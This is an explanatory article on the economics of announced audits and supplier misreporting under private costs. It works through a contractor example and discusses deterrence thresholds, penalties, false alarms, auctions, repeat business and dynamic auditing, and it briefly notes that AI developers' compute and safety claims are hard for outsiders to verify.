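# Do announced audits deter misreporting by suppliers whose costs cannot be observed?

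## What is an announced audit supposed to do?

In an audit, someone checks a claim made by someone else. In procurement, a supplier tells the buyer what a job cost, how much material went into it or that the work meets the specification, and the buyer sends someone to read the invoices or inspect the work. *Understanding contract audits* (2013) uses the term "contract audit" for a check that the buyer initiates to narrow the gap between what the seller knows and what the buyer knows. Such audits are common in government procurement, where there may be only one or a few possible sellers.

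In an announced audit, the buyer discloses the audit's likelihood, target or date before the supplier makes its claim. The announcement is meant to change what the supplier claims. An unannounced audit can still catch a lie and recover the money, but it cannot deter a supplier that did not expect to be audited.

### A contractor who knows what the job costs

Suppose a landlord asks a contractor to repair a gutter. The contractor knows the job will cost him $60 in labour, parts and travel, but the landlord cannot observe this. Other contractors, with more expensive crews or a longer drive, would need $100 for the same repair. So this contractor can ask for $100, and the landlord cannot tell him apart from a contractor who needs that much.

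The contractor's $60 cost is a private cost, one that the supplier knows and the buyer cannot observe. Reporting it as $100 is a misreport, a claim about cost, quantity or quality that the supplier knows to be false. If the landlord pays the $100, the contractor receives $40 more than the job cost him. Economists call this $40 an information rent, the extra profit a supplier earns because the buyer does not know its cost.

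Refusing to pay more than $60 would prevent overcharging, but it would also turn away contractors who truthfully report higher costs. Suppose half of the contractors have costs of $60 and half have costs of $100, and a working gutter is worth $150 to the landlord. If he refuses every claim above $60, he gains $90 on half of the gutters and nothing on the rest, an average of $45. If he pays everyone $100, he gains $50 every time, so he does better by accepting the overcharging. If a working gutter is worth $130 instead, refusing is better for him, but half of the gutters then go unrepaired even though each repair is worth more than it costs.

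There is some field evidence that setting a price limit protects an uninformed buyer poorly. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, sent laptops with slightly loosened memory modules to German computer repair shops. The correct repair was to push the modules back in, which required no new parts. Some customers told the shop to go ahead if the price stayed below €50, which was about right for a memory fault, and their average bill was not much lower than that of customers who said nothing. Others named a higher limit, based on a wrong but plausible diagnosis from the internet, and their average bill more than doubled. Customers can't tell which diagnosis is right, so naming a limit cost them money on average.

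Regulators of railways or water companies have the landlord's problem on a much larger scale. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Market power and regulation* (2014), a background paper on Jean Tirole's Nobel Prize in economics, describes the problem as paying a firm enough to make production worthwhile without spending tax money on unnecessarily high profits. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont proposed offering the firm a menu of contracts, designed so that each type of firm picks the one meant for it out of self-interest.

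A menu like this can work without any audit, but the buyer has to pay for honest reports. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) sets out the standard model, in which a firm's unit cost is either low or high. To stop the low-cost firm from exaggerating, the buyer must leave it at least the profit it could make by posing as a high-cost firm. If an honest high-cost firm just breaks even, that profit is the difference in unit cost multiplied by the quantity the high-cost firm would be asked to supply. The buyer can reduce this profit by ordering less from any firm that claims a high cost.

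Suppose the landlord has ten gutters to repair and offers contractors a choice of $880 for repairing all ten or $700 for repairing seven. A contractor whose costs are $60 a gutter makes $280 either way, so an extra dollar would persuade him to take the bigger contract. A contractor whose costs are $100 a gutter would lose $120 on the bigger contract, so he takes the smaller one and breaks even. Compared with paying everybody $100 a gutter, the landlord saves $120 when he hires the low-cost contractor, but three gutters go unrepaired when he hires the high-cost one.

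### What the audit adds

An audit gives the buyer another way to get the truth, by making it risky to lie. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) presents the classic model. A regulator sets prices based on the firm's own cost report, and can later pay for an audit that uncovers the cost the firm actually incurred. In the best policy, the regulator audits when the firm has reported a high cost, and orders a refund to consumers if the actual cost is lower than the report led the regulator to expect. The regulator does not audit low reports, because a firm gains nothing by making them falsely. In the gutter example, the buyer likewise has no reason to check a contractor who asks for $60.

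Whether the threat deters our contractor depends on how he weighs the $40 against a few other quantities. Two of these are the audit probability (p), which is the chance that a given claim is audited, and the detection rate (d), which is the chance that an audit of a false claim exposes it. We separate them because a supplier may know one and have to guess the other. As *Audits as Signals* (2014) points out, someone hiding assets in a foreign bank account has only a rough idea of how likely the tax authority is to find them.

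The false alarm rate (e) is the chance that an honest claim is wrongly judged false in an audit. A high e is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence. If honest contractors are punished nearly as often as dishonest ones, telling the truth does little to reduce a contractor's risk of punishment.

The penalty (F) is whatever the supplier loses when caught, beyond repaying the overcharge, such as a fine, a lost contract or a ruined reputation. Without a penalty, a contractor has nothing to lose by overcharging, because he only has to hand back the $40 if he is caught and keeps it otherwise.

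Finally, the buyer may not be able to commit to carrying out the audits it has announced. Once the contractor has submitted its claim, the landlord may prefer to save the auditor's fee. Armstrong and Sappington note that the policy of auditing high claims at a fixed frequency depends on the assumption that the regulator can commit to it.

Auditing may still not be worth the expense. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Understanding contract audits*, audits made buyers and sellers more likely to reach a deal, lowered prices and gave buyers a larger share of the gains from trade, but the cost of the audits could cancel out the buyers' gains.

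### Three things people mean by "announced"

Sometimes the buyer publishes an audit rule or probability. For example, the landlord might tell every contractor that he will audit one in five claims above $80. Each contractor then knows the odds of an audit, but not whether his own claim will be chosen.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, has had a published rule since 2013 about which hospital stays its private auditors may check. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied how hospitals reacted to it. The rule barred auditors from checking any stay that crossed two or more midnights, counting from the patient's arrival at the emergency department. Patients who arrived just after midnight were less likely to reach a second midnight than those who arrived just before, so their stays were more likely to be audited. Hospitals responded by admitting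 fewer of the patients who arrived just after midnight.

A buyer can also notify a named supplier that it will be audited, which raises p to nearly one for that supplier. But if every target gets a letter, a supplier without one learns that it won't be audited and has less reason to report truthfully. Lazear (2004) analyzes this trade-off in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, using the example of police and speeding drivers. When police are few, it is better to tell drivers where the police are, because at least nobody will speed on those roads. Secrecy is better when police are plentiful or the fine is large compared with the benefit of speeding, because drivers then obey the law everywhere.

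The third meaning is notice of the audit's date and scope, for example that the auditors will examine the payroll on 4 March. This gives the supplier time to find receipts or forge them. The notice can also arrive too late to deter misreporting. If the supplier sent his bill in January, notice in February cannot affect what he wrote, although it might prompt him to correct it.

*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of accreditation visits to 23 Danish public hospitals. The trial found no difference in adherence to the performance indicators between hospitals that had notice of the visit and hospitals that did not. This is a bit surprising, and it counts against the assumption that a warned organisation always tidies up in time. But with only 23 hospitals, the trial could have missed a modest effect, and hospital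 standards are probably harder to fix in a hurry than a set of invoices.

### Deterrence and detection

An audit programme can save a buyer money in two ways. It can deter a contractor whose true cost is $60 from claiming $100, or it can detect the false claim and recover the excess. Detection leaves a paper trail and a sum that the auditor can put in an annual report, but the savings from deterrence go unrecorded because the contractor never makes the false claim.

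The number of violations found is a very poor guide to how well a programme works. Suppose a city housing office audits 40 claims and reports violations in two of them. At least three situations would produce that number on average. Perhaps only 5% of the claims were false and the auditor caught them all, which would be a success if lying used to be more common. Perhaps half were false and the auditor caught one in ten, which would be a disaster. Or perhaps every claim was honest and the auditor wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, in which case both violations were reported against honest contractors.

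To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the claims of suppliers who face a stronger threat with those of similar suppliers who face a weaker one. Shi did this for Medicare's audits of hospital stays. Private firms carry out the audits, each in its own region, and some are much more aggressive than others, so she compared neighbouring hospitals on either side of a regional border before and after the programme expanded in 2011. Raising the share of admissions audited by one percentage point cut admissions by about 2%. Of the savings from the marginal audit, 89% came from admissions that no longer happened and 11% from payments that the auditors recovered.

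Medicare saved $24–29 for every dollar it spent on monitoring, but only roughly $3 of that came from recovered payments. According to Shi, policymakers counted only recovered payments when they judged whether the programme was worth its cost. The ratio of deterred to recovered money varies across settings. Other studies that she cites found seven dollars deterred for each dollar of settlement in whistleblower lawsuits, but only 42 cents for each dollar of adjustment in tax audits.

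A fall in claims isn't necessarily good either, because a supplier that fears an audit may drop honest claims along with false ones. For hospitals, this would mean sending home patients who needed to be admitted. Shi found no sign that the patients whom hospitals became less willing to admit were more likely to come back within thirty days, which suggests that the lost admissions were mostly of low value. Not all of them were misreports in the strict sense. Some unnecessary admissions are errors that a hospital has little reason to prevent while Medicare pays for them, and hospitals that were audited more heavily were more likely to buy software that checks whether an admission is medically necessary.

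### Cost, quantity and quality

What an audit can expose also depends on what the auditor checks. In a cost audit, the auditor goes through wages, receipts and subcontracts to establish what the supplier spent. If the contractor's records add up to $60, the auditor can reject his claim of $100. Cost padding, which means actually spending more than the work needs, passes this kind of audit because the inflated cost is real. The contractor could hire his cousin for the day, or take two days over a one-day job, and then truthfully report $100. Armstrong and Sappington describe a family of models, going back to Laffont and Tirole in 1986, in which the regulator sees the realised cost but doesn't know how much effort it would have taken to reduce it.

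An audit of quantity checks whether the supplier delivered what it billed. A car mechanic who cleans an old filter and charges for a new one has overcharged, in the terminology of Kerschbamer and colleagues, and anyone who opens the bonnet and knows what a new filter looks like can see this. The car's owner often can't, and *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* gives the example of an owner who can't see whether a broken part was repaired or replaced. Shi mentions a study of public works in which teams drilled core samples from roads and compared the material they found with the amounts the builders had reported. Drilling is slow and expensive, but it measures the material without relying on the builders' paperwork.

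Quality is usually the hardest to audit, because the auditor needs to know what good work would have been. If the mechanic fits a new filter when cleaning the old one would have been enough, the bill is accurate and the part is there, but the customer has paid for something he didn't need. Doing too little can be just as hard to detect. Economists call products and services "credence goods" when the buyer often cannot judge, even afterwards, whether he got what he needed. In the laptop experiment, the researchers could judge the repairs only because they had planted the fault themselves. An ordinary auditor lacks that knowledge and has to rely on expert judgement, which makes both missed lies and false alarms more likely.

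An AI developer is like the contractor in each of these respects. Customers, governments and the public cannot see how much computing power ("compute") it used to train or run a system, whether it did the computation it billed a customer for, or how good its safety work is. Some developers have made audit pledges, which are public promises to let an outside party assess their claims. It is much less clear whether such a pledge can provide verification, meaning evidence good enough that an outsider can rely on a claim without trusting whoever made it.

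## How large must the audit threat be to make honesty pay?

The contractor in the earlier example has a true cost of $60 but could claim $100. The buyer pays a claim of $100 in full, so an undetected lie gains him $40. If an audit exposes the lie, he repays the $40 and also loses F, which might be a fine or the value of future business. For now, we assume that the buyer can commit to its audit plan, that the contractor knows the plan, and that an audit always uncovers the truth.

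The lie gains him $40 with probability 1 − p and costs him F with probability p, so on average he gains 40(1 − p) − pF. Honesty pays when that is zero or less, which works out as:

p ≥ 40 / (40 + F)

If F is 0, the buyer must audit every claim of $100 (p = 1). If F is $60, auditing two claims in five is enough (p = 0.4), and if F is $160, one in five (p = 0.2).

At exactly 0.4, the contractor is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so the buyer can't count on him to be honest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which this indifference occurs at an audit probability of one in four. The payer's payoff is almost 1.875 if it audits slightly more often than that, but can drop to 0.25 at exactly one in four, because everyone who is indifferent may lie.

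The buyer may also misjudge the contractor's gain from lying. Suppose his true cost is $52, so he gains $48 by claiming $100. At p = 0.4 and F = $60, lying earns him $4.80 on average. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, adds a safety margin for such errors. If G is the gain from an undetected lie and δ is the margin, the audit probability must be at least (G + δ)/(G + F). If the buyer estimates G at $40 and adds a margin of $10, the minimum probability is 0.5, and the contractor with the $52 cost would lose $6 on average by lying.

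### When auditors make mistakes

Real auditors miss things. If an audit exposes a false claim only with probability d, the detection rate, the contractor's chance of exposure is p × d, and the condition becomes:

p ≥ 40 / (d(40 + F))

With F = $60 and d = 0.5, the buyer has to audit four in five claims instead of two in five. If d is below 0.4, even auditing every claim is not enough, and the buyer needs better auditors or a larger penalty.

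| Penalty F | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | impossible | impossible |
| $60 | 0.4 | 0.8 | impossible |
| $160 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| $360 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

*Lowest audit probability that makes honesty pay when a lie gains $40.*

Audits also condemn some honest claims. Suppose they condemn 5% of the honest claims they check (e = 0.05). At p = 0.4, a contractor whose cost really is $100 has a 2% chance of losing $100, which is the $40 he must hand back plus the $60 penalty. His expected loss is $2. He was only breaking even at $100, so he will turn the job down unless the buyer pays him for the risk.

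But a higher payment for high claims also makes lying more attractive, so the buyer has to audit slightly more often, which adds to the honest contractor's risk. Solving for the payment and the audit probability together gives an extra payment of 40e/(d − e). This is $2.11 if audits catch every lie, with p just above 0.41, and $4.44 if they catch half. As e approaches d, the extra payment grows without limit.

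The penalty F does not appear in that expression because a larger penalty makes each false alarm more harmful but also lets the buyer audit less often, and the two effects cancel out on average. If the buyer collects the penalty as a fine, wrongful fines return the extra payment on average. The extra payment is a real cost to the buyer if the penalty is instead a ruined reputation, because nobody gains what the honest contractor loses.

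In theory, even a very inaccurate audit can make honesty pay. Armstrong and Sappington show that if the buyer can set rewards and penalties of any size, and the supplier cares only about his average profit, any audit that is more likely to flag a liar than an honest supplier can remove all of the supplier's information rent. The buyer rewards the supplier generously when the audit supports a claim of high costs and penalizes him when it doesn't.

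Suppose the buyer audits every claim of $100, and the audit flags 10% of liars and 5% of honest contractors. The buyer could pay $140 to a contractor who passes and demand $660 from one who fails. An honest high-cost contractor then receives $100 on average, which covers his cost. A liar receives $60 on average, so he gains nothing. But few small businesses would sign that contract, because one honest contractor in twenty would do $100 worth of work and then owe $660.

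Uncertainty about the audit can discourage cheating. In *Randomness in tax enforcement*, Scotchmer and Slemrod (1989) found that in most cases the taxpayers in their model report more income when they are less sure how much an auditor would assess. A contractor who doesn't know how an auditor would value his travel time might likewise claim less of it. That would save the buyer money, but it would not necessarily make his report honest, since he might claim less than he is owed.

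### Which claims to audit

The underlying problem is that one party knows the facts and the other can learn them only by paying for a check. Economists call this "costly state verification", a term from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, people with uncertain incomes would benefit from insuring one another, but each person's income is private unless someone pays to verify it. Townsend offered this as one explanation for why so many financial contracts are simple debts, even though payments that varied with the borrower's circumstances would share risk better.

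A lender needs to inspect a borrower's books only when the borrower claims he can't repay in full, because a dishonest borrower would understate his income. A dishonest contractor would instead overstate his cost, so in procurement only claims of high cost are worth checking.

In Baron and Besanko's model of a regulated firm, even an honest firm could have to pay a refund if its costs turned out lower than it expected, because the audit reveals what the firm spent, not what it expected to spend.

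Baron and Besanko also found that, in an important case, the regulator can set prices without taking the audit into account, but the right audit plan still depends on the price. The gutter example shows roughly why. The landlord's terms determine how much a supplier can gain by lying, and therefore how often the landlord has to audit. If he orders ten gutters from anyone who claims $100 each, a lie is worth $400, and with a penalty of $420 he has to audit about 49% of high claims. If he orders only seven, a lie is worth $280, and with the same penalty he has to audit 40%.

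Auditing a random share of high claims can deter lying as well as auditing all of them, and it costs the buyer less. Suppose there are 100 contractors, half of them with a true cost of $100, and an audit costs the buyer $20. With F = $60, auditing all fifty high claims costs $1,000, while auditing two in five at random costs $400. Certain audits would leave a liar $60 worse off than an honest contractor, but the buyer only needs the liar to be no better off. Either plan prevents $2,000 of overcharging, provided that the contractors respond as the model assumes.

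In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied this question for a government that can observe a taxpayer's income only by paying for an audit. They concluded that, in very general circumstances, the government should audit some reports at random and reward the audited taxpayers it finds truthful.

The reward can partly replace a fine. Suppose the buyer pays only $80 for a claim of $100 and audits one such claim in four. If the audit confirms the claim, the buyer pays another $80. An honest high-cost contractor still gets $100 on average. A liar gains $20 three times in four, but one time in four he repays the $20 and loses another $60, so he gains nothing on average. The reward therefore lets the buyer cut its audits from two in five to one in four without raising the penalty. However, most honest high-cost contractors lose $20 on the job, and they have to be willing and able to bear that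 loss.

If any of these plans works as intended, every audit will find an honest contractor. In the example with 100 contractors, the buyer pays for twenty audits and recovers nothing, so it must be bound to carry them out.

### Rare audits with huge penalties

Audits cost money and fines cost little or nothing, so the cheapest way to deter misreporting would seem to be an enormous fine and very few audits. Economists usually trace this argument to Gary Becker's 1968 essay "Crime and Punishment". Zilberman notes in *Audits or Distortions* that the first theoretical work on tax evasion, published in 1972, built on it.

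With a penalty of $3,960, the buyer in the example needs to audit only one high claim in a hundred. At $20 an audit, that averages 20 cents per high claim. If the penalty were roughly ten times larger again, one audit in a thousand would be enough. Armstrong and Sappington confirm that with no limit on punishment, a regulator could get as close as it likes to the result it would achieve if it knew the firm's cost. Das and colleagues prove a related result for a payer facing many claimants. If penalties rise, the payer can save money by cutting audits in proportion, without changing anyone's incentive to be honest.

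Bankruptcy is the first limit on the audit threat. If the buyer can take only $200 from the contractor, including the $40 overcharge, the buyer has to audit at least one claim in five, whatever the penalty in the contract. A threat to take $4,000 from someone who has $200 is no stronger than a threat to take $200. This is why Jaag's formula uses the fine that the regulator can collect, and why Jaag describes unlimited fines as a theoretical benchmark.

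The law also limits penalties. Das and colleagues cite two examples. China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, while Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay the toll plus an administrative fee of up to $100. If the contractor had to repay his overcharge plus a fine of five times that amount, the buyer would need to audit one high claim in six, or one in eleven if the fine were ten times the overcharge. With a flat $100 fee, a 4% chance of being caught would be enough to deter a driver from evading a $4 toll, but deterring the contractor's $40 overcharge would require auditing about 29% of claims.

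When a cap on fines and a limited audit budget make the threat too weak to ensure honesty on its own, the supplier keeps some of his information rent. Suppose the buyer can impose a penalty of only $60 and can audit only a quarter of high claims. Lying then earns the contractor $15 on average, so the buyer can make him honest by paying $75 for a claim of $60. That is $15 more than his cost, but $25 less than the buyer would pay without audits.

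The buyer can also reduce the rent by ordering less from suppliers that claim high costs, as it would without audits. Armstrong and Sappington report that this distortion returns when penalties are capped. Jaag's model has a similar result. In it, a regulator can learn a fact either from a certificate with a fixed price or from a producer's report backed by random audits. Under audits, producers gain more from lying when their activity is larger, so the regulator must check more often. It therefore charges more for the activity than it would with certificates, even though it ends up equally well informed.

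Risk aversion is another limit, because auditors sometimes penalise honest contractors by mistake. With a 5% false alarm rate, the original plan gives an honest high-cost contractor a one in fifty chance of losing $100. The plan with the $3,960 penalty gives him a one in two thousand chance of losing $4,000. Both cost him $2 on average, but a contractor with only $4,000 in savings would reasonably want far more than $2 to accept the second. A large company might not care about the difference, so rare audits with huge penalties tend to favour big suppliers over small ones, regardless of who is honest.

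*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how badly audits can go wrong. The paper studies auctions for advertising space in which some advertisers harm third parties. Its audits punish harm rather than false statements about cost, but the same arithmetic applies. In its example, a harmful advertiser values the slot at 2 and a beneficial one values it at 1. The auctioneer audits each with a probability of 10%. An audit leads to a penalty 50% of the time for the harmful advertiser and 40% of the time for the beneficial one, so it only weakly distinguishes between them.

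To drive out the harmful advertiser, the penalty must exceed 40, which is twenty times what the slot is worth to it. But the beneficial advertiser leaves once the penalty exceeds 25. No single penalty can remove the harmful advertiser and keep the beneficial one, because the harmful advertiser's expected penalty is always 1.25 times the other's, while it has twice as much to gain from staying.

In procurement, the honest supplier with a thin margin is like the beneficial advertiser. If audits caught half of all lies but also wrongly rejected 40% of honest claims, the extra payment calculated earlier would be $160, and a contractor who passed would have to receive $260 for a $100 job. The landlord might as well pay everyone $100 and skip the audits. Parker and colleagues chose the 40% figure for illustration, so I would not treat it as typical of real auditors, but the example shows that a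 heavy penalty is a poor substitute for an accurate audit.

### More than two possible claims

Most suppliers can overstate their costs by many different amounts. Suppose costs can be $60, $80 or $100, and the penalty is still $60 on top of repaying the overcharge. If the buyer audits only $100 claims, and two in five of those, a contractor with a $60 cost can claim $80 without risking an audit. To deter that claim, the buyer must also audit a quarter of the $80 claims, since 20/(20 + 60) = 0.25.

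Das and colleagues study this problem for any number of levels. They assume that audits are always accurate and that the penalty is at least as large as the whole payment, which in the example means that F must be at least $60. For a claim at level k, the audit probability that leaves a liar with a payoff of u is:

p(k) = (payment for k − u) / penalty for k

A supplier lies when the most profitable lie would earn it more than the truth, and otherwise reports honestly. False reports therefore concentrate on whichever claims the payer has left most profitable. If the payer audits one claim too weakly, most false reports will make that claim, even if every other claim is well audited.

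In the simulations, the payer leaves the lowest claims unaudited and audits higher claims more often. It doesn't try to stop every lie when most people qualify for the top payment, because letting everyone claim it is cheaper. The same is true of the contractors if 95 out of 100 have a true cost of $100, because auditing two in five of their claims at $20 each costs $760 and prevents only $200 of overcharging.

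How much lying to tolerate also depends on whose interests count. An overcharge is a loss to the buyer but a gain to the contractor, so for society much of it is a transfer, but audits use up time and money. Das and colleagues accordingly find that the best policy for the payer alone is stricter than the best policy for the payer and claimants together.

They show that a buyer does at least as well by announcing its audit rates in advance as by waiting to see the claims, if it pays for each audit separately and penalties rise no faster than payments as claims get higher.

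A fixed audit budget makes lying harder to deter, because p then depends on how many other suppliers lie. In the earlier example, 100 contractors have costs of $60 or $100, half of each, and the penalty is $60. If everyone is honest, there are fifty high claims, and twenty audits are enough to give p = 0.4. But if all 100 contractors claim $100, the same twenty audits give p = 0.2, and a lie earns $20 on average, so each low-cost contractor has good reason to lie as long as the others do. A theorem that Das and colleagues prove for fixed budgets implies that this outcome remains possible under any audit plan until the buyer can afford more than forty audits, twice as many as it would need if everyone were honest.

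A buyer short of auditors can change what it gives claimants as well as whom it audits. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers someone dividing a resource among several people. Each person wants as much as possible, and only some of their claims can be checked. The best scheme randomly audits claims above a cutoff and adjusts the amounts people receive so that fewer of them have a reason to exaggerate. Both this model and that of Das and colleagues assume that an audit reveals the truth. Das and colleagues list noisy audits as an open problem, so there is not yet a comparable rule for a buyer who faces many possible claims, a fixed budget and auditors who make mistakes.

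## Do competition and repeat business strengthen the threat?

So far, only the audit and the penalty have kept the contractor honest. The landlord could also make several contractors bid against each other, or stop hiring one who cheats. Either can reduce the number of audits the landlord needs, but once contractors submit bids instead of cost reports, he has less misreporting to punish.

### Bids and cost reports

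In a first-price auction, the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid what he bid. Suppose two contractors compete for the gutter repair. Each is equally likely to have a cost of $60 or $100, and neither knows the other's cost. If a contractor with a $60 cost bids just under $100, he beats a high-cost rival and earns almost $40 at least half the time, so he averages about $20 or more. He therefore won't bid below $80, because even a certain win would earn him less than $20.

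When this contractor bids $85, he offers to do the job at that price. He makes no claim about what the job costs him, so an auditor who discovers the $60 cost has no false statement to punish. If the landlord also asks for a cost breakdown and the contractor lists wages he never pays, that is a misreport, and an audit can expose it.

Ball and Pekkarinen (2026), in *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, model an auction in which firms bid for an asset, such as a patent licence, and the winner later reports the income it earned. The seller audits only the income report. One of their examples is Cardiva Medical, which agreed in 2017 to buy assets from a medical device developer for $100,000 plus a 5% royalty on sales, with the royalty capped at $7.5 million. Cardiva had to submit quarterly sales reports, which the seller could have an independent accountant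 check.

In the model's best auction, the seller audits the winner whenever he reports income too low for the royalty to reach its cap. A winner caught underreporting pays only the royalties he still owes, so F is zero and the seller has to audit every such report. The model also covers procurement, with costs in place of income. The buyer would then share the winner's costs and audit any cost report high enough to increase the payment. This leaves the winner with less information rent than bidding alone would.

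### When competition is enough

With enough bidders, the landlord may not need to know anyone's cost. *Procurement Auctions* (Beil, 2010) discusses the open-descending auction, in which contractors underbid each other until only one is left, so the price stops near the runner-up's cost. If half of all contractors have a cost of $60 and the rest $100, the landlord pays $90 on average with two bidders, $67.50 with five and about $60.40 with ten. With ten bidders, a cost audit could hardly lower the price.

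Competition protects the landlord much less when there are only two or three bidders, or when the bidders collude. Ten contractors are no better than one if they agree that one of them will bid $100 and the others will bid more. An audit of the winner's costs would reveal a large profit, but not the agreement that produced it.

Competition also ends when the landlord signs the contract. Suppose the winner reports that the boards behind the gutter are rotten and asks for another $40. No rival is bidding for the extra work, so the landlord must again rely on a cost report that he can't check without an audit. This can undo much of what the auction achieved. In Italian public works, Decarolis (2013) found in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* that later renegotiation cancelled at least half of the savings from lower winning bids.

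Competition over price doesn't guarantee quality either. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) describes a data auction in which competition sets the price and verification checks the quality. Each seller states a price and how good its data are, and the seller with the best combined score wins. The winner's payment depends on the best losing score, so the winner can't earn more by quoting a higher price. A winner that exaggerated its quality fails verification and bears the cost of supplying the data without being paid. This assumes that the buyer can verify quality exactly. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, considers a buyer who can neither observe nor verify quality, and finds that the best auction restricts bids to certain intervals.

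### Auditing the lowest bidder

A very low bid can be a warning sign. The contractor may be cheap because his crew tends to walk off halfway through a job. *When the Highest Bidder Loses the Auction* notes that the most aggressive bidder is also the most likely to default.

*Optimal procurement auctions with audit* (Chillemi and Galavotti, 2025) studies a buyer who audits the reliability of the lowest bidder, then the next lowest, until one is satisfactory. The audit checks for the risk of default, not inflated costs, so a reliable contractor who bids $95 for a job that costs it $60 would have no reason to fear it.

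In Chillemi and Galavotti's model, firms with cheaper technologies are more likely to default. A first-price auction with these audits is likely to be the best mechanism if default risk doesn't rise too steeply as costs fall and the audit isn't too expensive. They also derive a threshold that determines which firms the buyer should audit. In some other cases, the buyer does better by choosing the winner, and whom to audit, at random at some stage.

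The gutter example suggests why the steepness matters. Suppose an abandoned job costs the landlord $200, and the cheaper of two contractors would save him $40. If the cheaper contractor is 10 percentage points more likely to abandon the job, the added risk costs the landlord $20 on average, so the cheaper contractor is still the better choice. At 30 percentage points, the added risk costs $60, which is more than the saving, so the lowest bidder is the worse choice. The landlord can't fix this by hiring the highest bidder, because then everyone would bid high. Drawing lots would at least give the more reliable contractor an even chance.

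### The value of future business

Repeat business gives a contractor something to lose even if the landlord can't fine him. Suppose the landlord pays the reported cost plus a $5 margin, hires the same contractor every period, and drops him for good if an audit exposes a lie. If the contractor's discount factor is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents to him today, and his future profit is worth 5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $45.

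Without a fine or future business, the landlord would have to audit every claim of $100. Losing future business acts as a $45 penalty, which lowers the required audit probability to 40/(40 + 45), or about 47%. If the contractor cared much less about the future, with a discount factor of 0.5, he would have only $5 to lose, and the landlord would need to audit 89% of high claims. A contractor on his last job before retirement has no future business to lose, so the landlord would again have to audit every high claim.

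The landlord also has to pay for this threat. If half of all claims are high and an audit costs $20, auditing every high claim costs an average of $10 per job. Auditing 47% of high claims costs $4.71, but the $5 margin brings the total to $9.71. Repeat business therefore saves him only $0.29 per job if he pays the margin just to give the contractor something to lose. If he would have paid the margin anyway, it saves him $5.29, more than half of his audit costs.

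Competition can weaken this threat. If rivals push the margin down to $1, the contractor has only $9 of future profit to lose, and the landlord must audit 82% of high claims. But rivals also make it easier to replace a contractor who cheats.

A long relationship can also give suppliers more reason to hide their costs at the start. *Sequential Procurement with Limited Commitment* (Fugger, Gretschko and Pollrich, 2019) studies a buyer who chooses a long-term supplier by auction but can't promise not to renegotiate later. In a first-price auction, suppliers may all submit the same high bid so that the buyer doesn't learn their costs. Second-price auctions, which pay the winner the second-lowest bid, still have an efficient equilibrium.

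### Keeping score

Dropping a contractor after one bad audit is harsh if auditors make mistakes. A scheme called dynamic auditing uses a running score instead. It was designed for clients who reimburse a contractor's reported cost plus a fixed margin and can't easily fine him because the audit evidence is too noisy.

In each period, the client decides whether to give the job to the contractor or to a more expensive alternative whose cost it knows. If the contractor gets the job, the client also decides whether to audit his bill. Both decisions depend on the contractor's score, which starts at zero. The score falls when he bills more than his known average cost and rises when he bills less, and the client adjusts it for what audits find. An honest contractor's score therefore stays level on average.

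The contractor gets every job without an audit while his score stays above an audit threshold. If it falls below that threshold, he still gets the jobs, but the client audits every bill. If it falls below a lower dismissal threshold, the client uses the alternative for the rest of the phase. Each phase lasts a fixed number of periods, after which the score returns to zero and a new phase begins. In the designers' illustration, a contractor who always overbilled by 5% went unaudited for five periods, was audited in the next two and then lost the work for the rest of the phase.

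A contractor can still profit from overbilling, but only until his score runs low. If he can overbill by about $200 before the client drops him, and a phase lasts 100 jobs, he gains roughly $2 per job. If he overbilled by more, he would lose his margin on all the remaining jobs. When phases are long enough and the contractor values future business enough, the client can make the gain per job as small as it likes, which is why the designers call honesty nearly optimal.

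In the numerical tests, with billing every two weeks, an honest contractor gave up at most 7–9% of what he could have earned with the best dishonest strategy. If the contractor billed honestly, the client paid about 4% more than it would have if it had known his costs. These gaps are small, but some contractors might well overbill for an extra 7%.

The scheme can work without any audits if the client knows the contractor's average cost, because the client can detect persistent overcharging from the bills alone. Audits still help in that case if they are cheap enough, because they make honesty more attractive and lower the client's total cost. If the client doesn't know the average cost, it needs audits, and it starts each phase by auditing a run of jobs to estimate that average.

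Dynamic auditing also discourages cost padding, because padded bills still exceed the average that the client expects. The designers prove this for a client that already knows the average. A client that has to learn the average from audits is presumably more exposed, because the contractor could pad his costs while the client is still learning.

### Auditing past offenders more often

A regulator usually can't take its business elsewhere, but it can inspect some firms more often than others. In 1988 Winston Harrington used this to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are low. His scheme has a lenient group with few inspections and small fines, and a strict group with more inspections and larger fines. A firm caught breaking the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one. If an inspection there finds it compliant, it has some chance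 of moving back.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University. Participants in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Each period had a 90% chance of being followed by another.

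In one version, compliance cost 200 per period, and a participant who passed an inspection in the strict group had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient one. The expected fine in the strict group was 150, so in any single period complying cost more than breaking the rules. But a participant who always broke the rules in the strict group would stay there and expect to pay 1,500 in total, compared with about 877 for one who complied there and broke the rules after each return to the lenient group. When the chance of return was 10%, complying in the strict group and breaking the rules in the lenient one cost about 1,737, so never complying was cheaper.

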